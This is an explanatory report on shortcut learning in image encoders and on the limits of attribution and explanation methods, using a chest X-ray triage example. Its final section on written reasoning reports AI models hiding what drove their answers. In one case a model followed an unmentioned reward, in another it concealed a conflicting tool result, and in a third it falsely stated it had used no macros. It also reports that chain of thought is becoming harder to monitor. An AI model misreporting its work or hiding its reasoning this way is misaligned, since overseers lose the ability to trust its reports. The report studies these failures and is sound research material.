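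All three self-supervised models matched photographs of fish by the people holding them and largely ignored the fish. When tested on photographs with people, weighted so that no kind of fish dominated, the Barlow Twins classifier lost 7.5 points and the SimCLR classifier lost 3.6. In more than 70% of their errors, they predicted one of the six kinds of fish most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised model.

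The fish result is strongest for Barlow Twins, which did clearly worse on photographs with people than on those without. SimCLR did about equally badly on both, so its drop must have at least one other cause. The truck test gives clearer evidence because the team changed only the logo.

### Missed defects in industrial inspection

Manufacturers usually have many pictures of good products and few of faulty ones, so inspection software often learns only what good products look like. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind, called D2Neighbors, which scores an image by its distance from the closest training images:

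$$o(x)=\operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2$$

Here $u_j$ are the images of good products, and softmin is a smoothed version of the minimum. Images with a high score count as defective. The detector worked well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

A pixel heat map raised little concern because it mostly marked the defects, along with some background. The team then added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back without changing it, so they could attribute the score to coarse shapes or fine detail. Much of the unexplained background contribution came from fine detail, such as the stripes in wood and the hairs of a toothbrush.

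Next, the team simulated a factory that keeps the same models but switches to a better way of shrinking its images, one that smooths jagged edges. Much of the fine grain disappeared and the anomaly scores fell. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

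### Causes and repairs

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to how the models learn than to flaws in the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train by matching crops of one image. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops and is enough to match the crops, so the model gains little from learning about the fish. A logo in the corner often gets cut off, which may be why these models ignore it. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so lettering and faces are useful to it. The inspection detectors don't filter out fine grain, which supervised networks tend to learn to do.

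*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, had already found signs of this. It compared how well a detector found defects with how well its heat maps matched the defects that people had marked. For toothbrushes, one deep detector scored 96.4 out of 100 on detection but only about 20 on matching the marked defects. Different types of detector failed in different ways, and combining them helped.

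If this account is right, the encoder in the X-ray case may capture small findings poorly, because it was also trained to match crops. A small pneumothorax at the top of one lung appears in only some crops of a film, while the exposure settings affect all of them.

To repair CLIP, the team removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing five raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without hurting accuracy on the original photographs, but removing twenty lowered accuracy on both sets to 81.2%. For the inspection detectors, the team blurred all images before training. After the change of resizing method, D2Neighbors then reached an F1 score of 0.93 instead of 0.80, and PatchCore reached 0.96. The repairs worked well, but each targeted a flaw the team had already identified, and the team reported no repairs for the X-ray classifier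 or the fish.

### Hospital signatures

In pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, the shortcut is often the hospital itself. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently, and pretrained models pick up these differences. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the effect in ten models on 2,000 small images of tissue from five organs and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and computed

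$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

summed over all images. A value below 1 means that the centre shapes the representation more than the cancer does. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's representations named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

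The ability to identify the centre does no harm by itself, but de Jong and colleagues also traced errors to it. They classified each image by the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When this method got the cancer type wrong with Phikon-v2, the closest images of the wrong type came from the patient's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every model. When *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026, BIFOLD reported that the hospital a sample came from could be identified from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated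 with healthy tissue.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of seven models on soft-tissue tumours, found that several coped well with different stains and scanners, particularly when the labelled training set included a few slides with varied staining. Using a larger model may not help much. BIFOLD reported that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, but *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that mid-sized models were at least as resilient as the largest.

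There is less evidence for chest X-rays. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured agreement between 153 pairs of models on 2,500 chest films. Agreement depended more on a film's source dataset and X-ray angle than on the medical findings. No pair agreed differently within one manufacturer's machines than across manufacturers. X-ray encoders may therefore respond to the source of a film but not much to the make of machine, and a buyer can't assume the pathology figures apply to them.

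### What reduced the problem

Developers can make some repairs without changing the encoder, such as adjusting the colours of the slides or correcting the representations statistically. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), even combining these two methods did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres in the 20-model study. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, placed a small trainable adapter after the frozen encoder. A second network is trained to predict the hospital from the adapter's output, while the adapter is trained to make that prediction fail. This made the hospital much harder to predict and maintained or improved disease classification.

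Retraining part of the encoder has produced larger gains on a revised index from the 20-model study:

$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

*SO* counts neighbours of the same class from other centres, and *OS* counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre, so the best possible score is 1. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average for ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node tissue had clustered by scanner and hospital, but after fine-tuning they clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer, even though none of the five hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues, who work at the company Waiv, did not describe their training method, and they acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how a clinical tool would perform.

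*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a complete method called SPECTRA. It uses slides of the same tissue in 13 stains and on 7 scanners. The model is given a small piece of tissue in one combination of stain and scanner and has to identify the piece from the same spot among 900 pieces in another combination. All 900 share one stain and one scanner, so the model can't use either to tell them apart.

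The index rose for all seven models the SPECTRA team tried. For Phikon-v2, it rose from 0.470 to 0.836. The team used the same index to decide when to stop training, so these gains may be slightly overstated, but average results on separate tests of gene expression and slide classification also improved. For several models, though, predicted probabilities became less reliable. A triage tool that flags films at a fixed score of 0.70 would need its threshold rechecked after such a repair.

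This method is hard to apply to X-rays. A laboratory can scan one slide on seven machines, but nobody should X-ray a patient seven times to train a model. The encoder company would have to simulate the differences between machines or find patients who had two X-rays for medical reasons.

### A procedure for the X-ray tool

The triage company can combine these methods into a routine check. It has the encoder's weights, which BiLRP requires. The figures below are invented.

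1. Choose pairs. The company takes 100 pairs of films that show a pneumothorax and have similar representations, half from one hospital and half from different hospitals. It adds pairs made of a false alarm and the labelled film most similar to it, because a shortcut is easiest to see where it has caused an error.

2. Inspect the shared features. A radiologist and an engineer each write down what the strongest link in each pair connects. In 64 of the 100 pneumothorax pairs, it connects two chest drains.

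3. Form a suspicion that a test could disprove. "The tool relies on artefacts" is too vague. "A drain raises the score whether or not the film shows a pneumothorax" tells the testers which films to collect.

4. Build a test set that breaks the shortcut. It needs films with a pneumothorax and no drain, and films with a drain and no pneumothorax. Where real films are scarce, testers can edit them, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the truck logos. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that makes such edits to chest X-rays. For tissue slides, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate staining changes of a known size, so that testers can link a loss of accuracy to a particular change.

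5. Measure each subgroup separately, as in this table.

| Films | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 450 | 432 (96%) |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 300 | 213 (71%) |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 200 | 76 (38%) |
| Neither | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |

The tool flags 86% of the 750 films with a pneumothorax, but it misses 29% of those from patients without a drain. Triage matters most for these patients, because those with a drain have already received treatment. The tool would fail the hospital's check on the pretrained model, which requires about 255 flags out of 300.

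The drain may not be responsible for the gap between 96% and 71%, because doctors tend to put drains into patients with a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. The testers should compare cases of similar size, then remove the drain from copies of some films and score them again. If the scores fall sharply, the drain is the likely cause, provided that the same kind of edit elsewhere on the film doesn't lower them too.

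Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, offer a framework and public code for finding and repairing shortcuts. They tested it on four medical datasets and several types of network, including the vision transformers used in many recent encoders. Kauffmann and colleagues ran their BiLRP tests on an older type of network, so the triage company may need different LRP rules for its encoder.

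Once the company has confirmed a shortcut, it has to decide where to repair it. Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the pretrained model, because otherwise every company that builds on it must repeat the work. That makes sense for hospital signatures, which should play no part in a diagnosis, but less so for chest drains, because another customer may be building a tool that checks whether a drain is in the right place. For drains, the triage company should retrain its own classifier with more films that show a drain or a pneumothorax but not both. This takes little work apart from labelling the films.

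### What the procedure misses

Step 2 depends on people, who notice only artefacts they can recognise. A drain or a line of text stands out, but a difference in staining or exposure is harder to spot because it affects the whole image. BiLRP might then link lung to lung, and the radiologist would approve a match that rests on the grain the machine leaves in the image. The inspection detector had a similar problem: its pixel maps looked mostly sound until the team separated the frequencies. Sparse autoencoders, which sort a model's internal activity into separate features, can suggest candidates nobody thought of, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

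An auditor can search for hospital signatures without relying on visual judgement. The auditor collects equal numbers of films with and without a pneumothorax from each hospital, trains a simple classifier to guess the hospital from the 768 numbers, and compares its accuracy with chance. The auditor can also count neighbours, as de Jong and colleagues did. Neither test requires the encoder's weights, so the hospital's right to receive the 768 numbers for its test films is enough. Both tests need a record of where each film came from, and they can't reveal a shortcut based on something nobody recorded, such as a change in one hospital's image-processing software.

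The procedure also looks for things the encoder should have ignored, but a finding may be missed because the encoder left something out. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) concludes that frozen encoders lose information about small lesions, and the same could happen with a small pneumothorax. To check, the company can group its test films by the size of the pneumothorax and retrain the classifier with more examples of small ones. If the classifier still misses them, the 768 numbers may not contain enough information to detect them, and the company would have to use the encoder's separate outputs for each part of the image or change the encoder. In that case, more labels would not have raised the score for film 4471.

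## Explaining a single output

The checks on the encoder show what the triage tool tends to rely on across hundreds of films. An investigator also has to explain a single score, the 0.31 for film 4471. Software for this usually produces heat maps, Shapley values or counterfactuals, and each supports a narrower claim than most readers expect.

### Heat maps

The simplest heat map shows the gradient. Software runs a film through the encoder and classifier, then works backwards to calculate how quickly the score would change with each pixel. A gradient of 0.002 means that brightening that pixel slightly, with all others unchanged, would raise the score at a rate of 0.002 per grey level. This holds only for tiny changes. Suppose a film shows two clear signs of a pneumothorax, and either is enough for a score of 0.99. Dimming one of them slightly barely changes the score, so the gradient is close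 to zero at pixels that decided the result. Gradient maps also look speckled, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the film with random noise added.

Integrated gradients compares the film with a baseline, often a black image. The software fades the film in from the baseline in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

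$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the film, *x'* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the film. Each result is a pixel's share of the difference between the model's scores for the film and the baseline, and the shares add up to that difference. The baseline matters a great deal for X-rays. A pneumothorax is air, which looks dark, and with a black baseline the formula gives any fully black pixel a share of zero, regardless of how that pixel affects the model's score.

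Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. It takes the grid of features in a late layer, weights each feature by its effect on the score and stretches the result over the film. If an encoder divides a 518-pixel-wide film into 37 columns, each cell of the map is 14 pixels wide. In a vision transformer, each cell's late-layer features also contain information from other cells, so a bright cell may not show where the evidence was.

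Layer-wise relevance propagation, the basis of BiLRP, can also explain a single score. It divides the score among the input pixels according to a chosen rule, and each pixel's share is its relevance. A different rule gives a different relevance map.

Film 4471 poses another problem for all these methods. The investigator wants to know why a collapsed lung did not raise the score more, but a map of positive contributions shows only which parts of the film contributed to the score of 0.31.

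### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. For a model, the players are features, such as a patient's age or a region of a film, and the winnings are the output. SHAP, the best-known software for this, computes for each feature *j*

$$\Phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq[d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(J\cup j)-v(J)\big]$$

Here *d* is the number of features and *J* is a set of features that excludes *j*. The value *v(J)* is the model's average output when the features in *J* keep their real values and the software replaces the rest. The bracket is the change from adding *j*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *J* come before *j*. A Shapley value of 0.20 means that adding the feature raises the output by 0.20 on average over all orders. Removing the feature would not necessarily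 lower the output by 0.20.

A small example shows the difference. Two models each take two inputs, both equal to 1, and a missing input counts as 0.

| Inputs present | Product: x₁·x₂ | Average: 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the product model, adding x₁ changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes after x₂, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In the average model, adding x₁ changes the output by 0.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 0.5. The same holds for x₂. Both models therefore have the same explanation, 0.5 for each input, but removing one input lowers the output to 0 in the product model and to 0.5 in the average model.

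Suppose the inputs are two signs of a pneumothorax: a visible lung edge and missing lung markings beyond it. The product model outputs 1 only if both signs are present, while the average model outputs 0.5 if only one is. If a rib hides one sign, a radiologist needs to know which model she has, but she can't find out from Shapley values or integrated gradients, because both methods give 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. Plain gradients give 1 and 1 for the product and 0.5 and 0.5 for the average, correctly predicting the effect of removing one sign. But they also predict that removing both signs will lower the product by 2, when it can only fall by 1.

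The number of combinations doubles with every feature, reaching about a million for 20 regions, so for images the software groups pixels and samples the combinations. The result also depends on how the software fills in a "missing" region. It can use black, the same region from other films or a likely completion of this film, and the Shapley values may differ each time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many failures and disagreements of attribution methods to such unstated choices and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The triage company should at least state the baseline and the replacement rule for every heat map it shows.

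### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different decision. For film 4471, it would be an altered film that scores at least 0.70. Ideally, the software finds the smallest change *v* that alters the decision *c*:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x+v)\neq c(x)$$

In practice, a counterfactual search stops at a nearby input without proving that no closer one exists. The result shows only that this one altered input gets a different decision. A slightly different input, or one changed further in the same direction, might not.

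The smallest change to an image that alters the triage tool's output is often a faint pattern that nobody can see and no X-ray machine would produce. A useful counterfactual has to look like a real X-ray, which requires an image-editing model such as *RoentMod*. The explanation then depends on the editing model as well as the triage tool.

### Mathematical limits

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that pairs like the product and the average exist for almost any question about how a flexible model responds to a feature.

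The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. Linearity means if a model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

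Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases from its current value. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a rise, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a fall, whichever model of the class is in use. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

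The one-input models *x* and 3*x* − 2*x*² both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. Any complete method therefore has to give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases, even though raising the input slightly above 1 increases *x* and decreases 3*x* − 2*x*². In general, a flexible model can be altered far from the input to produce any attribution without changing how it behaves nearby.

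The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain such bends, as ordinary neural networks are. Because the theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, it doesn't show that the attributions for one trained network are wrong. It does show that satisfying completeness and linearity is not enough. SHAP satisfies both, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

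Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the methods do better on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, some simpler methods, including gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some tasks. LIME scores many altered copies of an input and fits a weighted sum to the results. On images, every method was close to guessing, but these tests treated single pixels as features, and a hospital would ask about whole regions.

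The theorem does not apply to every case. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. A more general method is to change the feature many times and record the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate. At 50 films a second, this would take less than seven minutes.

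Scoring groups of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a reader learns from an explanation beyond the output itself. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 0.31. The reader can consider every model the bank might have used that gives this score, and rule out those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this also rules out some pattern of scores for other applicants. Otherwise, the reader has learned nothing certain from it about how the bank's model treats anyone else.

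| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with a limit on their slope | Smooth functions with limits on their slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Nearby counterfactual | Deep trees and continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | None of the classes above | All of the classes above |

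Provably nearest counterfactuals are more informative because they describe a whole region, in which every input closer than the counterfactual gets the original decision. Seeing more of the other explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative, because a complex enough model can match each one by changing its behaviour in a tiny region.

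Both papers are right about gradients. A gradient correctly describes how the model behaves in a small enough neighbourhood of the input. But without more knowledge of the model, nobody can say how small that neighbourhood must be, and it may contain no other real applicant.

Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data, and they consider what a reader can conclude with certainty, not what is probable. Most of the proofs assume that data can fall anywhere in the input space, whereas X-rays make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns. SHAP may not be more informative when the data is restricted in this way. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs are always equal, and SHAP becomes uninformative even for simple functions because it also depends on the model's outputs for input combinations that never occur. Günther and colleagues still consider such explanations useful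 for exploring data and finding bugs.

Some compliance ratings score SHAP much higher. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives it five out of five both for leaving out irrelevant features and for not missing relevant ones. ChatGPT proposed the scores, and the researchers revised them after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores only compare methods with one another and do not prove legal compliance. A supplier that cites these ratings still has to show that its SHAP values match its own model.

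### Tests of faithfulness

One common test of a heat map replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied this test to a small model that recognises crop diseases, and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. Randomising the classifier reduced the correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Much of the SmoothGrad map therefore came from simple structure in the picture, such as edges. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which randomising the last three layers left the maps from a relevance method called SplitLRP almost unchanged.

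Larger pretrained models mostly passed the weight-randomisation test. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), random weights generally changed the maps of pretrained vision transformers a great deal. But across the models in the study, shuffling the pixels, which destroys the picture, changed most gradient-based maps only slightly. A map can therefore depend on the weights and still be a poor guide to what in the image mattered. In the X-ray case, the tester should randomise the classifier's 769 parameters separately from the encoder. If the map stays the same, it shows what the encoder responds to in general and cannot explain a pneumothorax score.

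Deletion tests better address what a hospital wants to know. The tester removes the highest-ranked parts of the image first and records how fast the score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked parts first. Both tests require a replacement for the missing parts, and the choice of replacement can determine which explanation method performs best.

Suppose a model computes 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 5, so a good map should rank *b* first. If the tester instead adds the same amount of noise to each input, the noise in *a* has three times the effect, so *a* should come first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 for *a* and 5 for *b*, which matches the ranking from the zeroing test, while the plain gradients, 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, match the ranking from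 the noise test.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same instability in real networks. When the team compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, the ranking in the deletion test changed with the replacement, as it did for a vision transformer. Rankings in the insertion test were steadier, but this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images so incomplete that they looked nothing like the training data. The team designed a replacement suited to each model, which reduced the problem.

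Deletion and insertion tests on large models give mixed results. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), attribution maps for a vision transformer scored 0.20 higher on insertion than a random order of pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. In pruned versions of the model, this advantage was larger, but the insertion score divided by the model's confidence was lower. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested another set of vision transformers and reported faithfulness scores of 0.27 for attention rollout (an older method), 0.34 for relevance propagation and 0.38 for its own new method. It replaced missing patches only with zeros.

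*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods on models that reason about images and text. Its own method scored 0.60 on insertion when the model answered correctly and 0.59 when it answered wrongly. If that holds for X-rays, a faithful map does not indicate that the model's score is right. New methods usually score best in the papers that introduce them, and Picard and colleagues' results give reason to ask whether those methods would still score best if the test used a different replacement for the removed parts of the input.

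Tests of explanation methods for language models can also reward the wrong thing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a measure in which words with higher scores were more likely to stay in the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 word fragments on average, while gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores therefore beat all six established methods on one version of the measure. Huang and Chan then made every method keep the same expected number of fragments and tested the language models Llama and Mistral. The methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed the context or the methods had ranked the most important words wrongly.

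A hospital can limit these problems by removing only a small part of each film, specifying in the contract what replaces it, and testing at least two replacements. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) limits removal in this way for models that combine images and text, measuring the effect after the first 10%, 20% and 30% is removed. The hospital should also cover random areas of the same size, since a score may fall simply because the film looks strange.

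Another test is to plant a feature whose role the tester knows. For example, the triage company could add a small mark to most training films with a pneumothorax, retrain the classifier and check whether the heat maps highlight the mark. Pahde and colleagues planted a change in brightness in chest X-rays used to train a vision transformer. One method of searching the model's internal relevance scores found a clear cluster of altered films, but another did not. In endoscopy images with a planted timestamp, none of the typical patterns the software extracted focused mainly on the timestamp.

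A planted mark can mislead testers in two ways. If the model never learned to use the mark, a map that ignores it is correct, so the tester must first confirm that removing the mark changes the score. A map may also highlight the mark only because it is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) used watermarks and changes in lightness to separate conspicuousness from usefulness for the task, and concluded that conspicuousness affects the maps more.

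Testers can also compare several methods on the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between explanations was below 0.5. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts. It measured agreement between two methods by dividing the number of important words both selected by the number either selected. SHAP and LIME, one of the closest pairs, averaged 0.31. In one correctly sorted abstract about the nervous system, all five methods had no important word in common. A model's explanations of its own output can also conflict. According to *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), the features that ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 rated as important were often not the ones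 they would change to alter the answer.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because gradients and Shapley values measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since SHAP and integrated gradients both give each input of the product model 0.5, which is not the effect of removing either one. Comparing a map with one from a competitor's product is a weak check, because *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that maps agree far less between network designs than within the same design.

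A heat map can be faithful to a model without agreeing with radiologists. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark in which seven heat-map methods all did significantly worse than radiologists at locating findings on chest X-rays. Some of those maps may have been faithful to models that relied on something other than the findings. If the triage tool relies on a chest drain, a faithful map should highlight the drain, even though a radiologist would mark the lung.

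### Explanation cards

If an explanation is informative only when the model behaves simply near the input, the provider can check whether it does and report the result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes explanation cards based on this idea. A card supplements an ordinary explanation with the region in which it remains valid and instructions on what the reader may conclude from it.

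In their loan example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with a balance of $14,000. She expects to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people the same advice. The counterfactual supports none of these assumptions, and with a complex model they could all be false.

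To make a card, the bank looks for a range of values for each feature such that every applicant within all the ranges would get the loan. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region around it is informative. They prove the same for a counterfactual with a region around the original applicant in which everyone is refused and the same change would reverse the decision. The bank must report the size of the region so that the applicant can see when the advice is useless to her, for example because it works only for someone who is exactly 32.

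The researchers made a sample card from a decision tree trained on old German credit records. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and her housing and other loans make no difference. A change in her job or number of dependants may alter the decision. According to the card, the model refuses similar applicants under 26.5 for the same reason, and the same advice applies to them. The checking account condition would also be useful to an auditor, who could ask the bank why it matters.

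A second card is for a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old heart patient. If SHAP values rise with age among similar patients, the doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one of the paper's examples, the values did rise, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers changed only the patient's age. The card therefore shows the smallest and largest changes in predicted risk from varying the age of each of the 50 most similar patients. If the gap is wide, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to predict the effect of age.

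Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act and help deployers prepare explanations under Article 86. They have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, which would require a user study.

### Cards for images and text

The cards work for tabular data because each column has a name and a person can understand a range of values. A range for each pixel would be useless, because moving a film sideways by one pixel changes almost every value without changing anything of medical importance.

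For X-rays, the triage company would need a list of changes radiologists recognise, such as those in the width of the air gap, the exposure and the patient's position. It would also need an editor that makes one change at a time, control edits like those in the chest-drain test, and radiologists to confirm that the edited films look real. Software can calculate the exact region in which an explanation holds for a small decision tree, but for a large image encoder the company can usually only test a sample of edits, so the card has to give a success rate instead of a guarantee.

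Words can't be varied along a scale, so a card for text would list the kinds of change the company tested. The company could reword a referral note without changing its meaning, then change one fact at a time, such as "no chest pain" to "chest pain". If the output is a written report, the card must also state which sentence it explains.

An invented card for film 4471 might read:

> The tool scored this film 0.31 and did not flag it. An edited copy with an air gap of 3 cm instead of 1 cm scored 0.74, enough for a flag. With the wider gap, the tool also flagged 188 of 200 copies with other exposures and small rotations, but only 11 of 40 copies edited to look as if the patient was lying down. The tool may therefore fail to flag some films with a 3 cm gap.

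The 188 flags suggest a true rate of at least about 90% for edits of that kind. The card would give the patient the kind of what-if answer that the EU Court suggested, and give the hospital a reason to test the tool on real films of patients lying down.

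## Reading a model's stated reasoning and internal activity

The explanation card for film 4471 is based on tests that change the film and record the new score. Large models offer two other sources of evidence. A model that produces text can write out reasons for its answer, and anyone who has a model's weights can record its internal activity, the numbers its layers pass on while processing an input. The triage tool returns only a score, so written reasons would matter only if the company added written reports. The tool does have internal activity, and the log already stores 768 of those numbers for each film.

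### Written reasons

Reasons a model writes after its answer cannot have produced that answer, though they may still describe its causes correctly. Reasons it writes beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought, can influence the answer because a language model generates each word based on the text before it. But the answer may already be fixed before the model writes the first word of its reasoning.

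Testers can measure the faithfulness of written reasons by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without the hint and keep the cases in which the answer moves to the one the hint suggests. Then they count how many of those texts admit that the hint made a difference:

$$F=\frac{\text{moved answers whose text credits the hint}}{\text{all moved answers}}$$

Suppose the triage company adds a report writer, and testers insert the remark "previous reader saw no pneumothorax" into the referral notes for 200 films that show one. In this invented test, 74 reports change to "no pneumothorax", and 45 of those cite the remark as a reason. *F* is therefore 61%, far below the 95% in the hospital's contract. Some reports may change by chance, so the testers should also run the original notes twice. If six reports change in the same way without the remark, chance may explain six of the 74, but excluding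 six would raise *F* only to 66%.

The grader must count only reports that credit the remark with influencing the conclusion, not those that quote it but attribute the conclusion entirely to the film.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran a small version of this test on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. When they asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, Opus always gave one. After they added a line of code to its standing instructions specifying a reward of 0.2 for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, so *F* was zero. The task is artificial, and the researchers call the behaviour brittle. The sample reply is also just "42", which left little room to mention the reward.

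Two of their other cases look more like real work. In one, a user gave Opus a sum and told it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, so a reader would have assumed the tool had confirmed the answer. In the other, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to write a script without macros, which are stored shortcuts for a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none.

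Written reasons may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A supplier that replaces the language model behind its report writer should therefore repeat the hint test, even if the new model is more accurate.

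Testers can use a similar method to check a driving model that writes out its reasons. If it writes "slowing for the pedestrian on the right", they can delete the pedestrian from the recording and replay the scene. If the car still slows down as much, the pedestrian was probably not the reason it slowed.

All these tests cover only the influences that testers think of. A report-writing model could list every misleading remark in a referral note that influenced it and still omit that it had based its conclusion on a chest drain visible in the film. Testers should therefore plant hints in the films as well as the notes.

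### Sparse autoencoders

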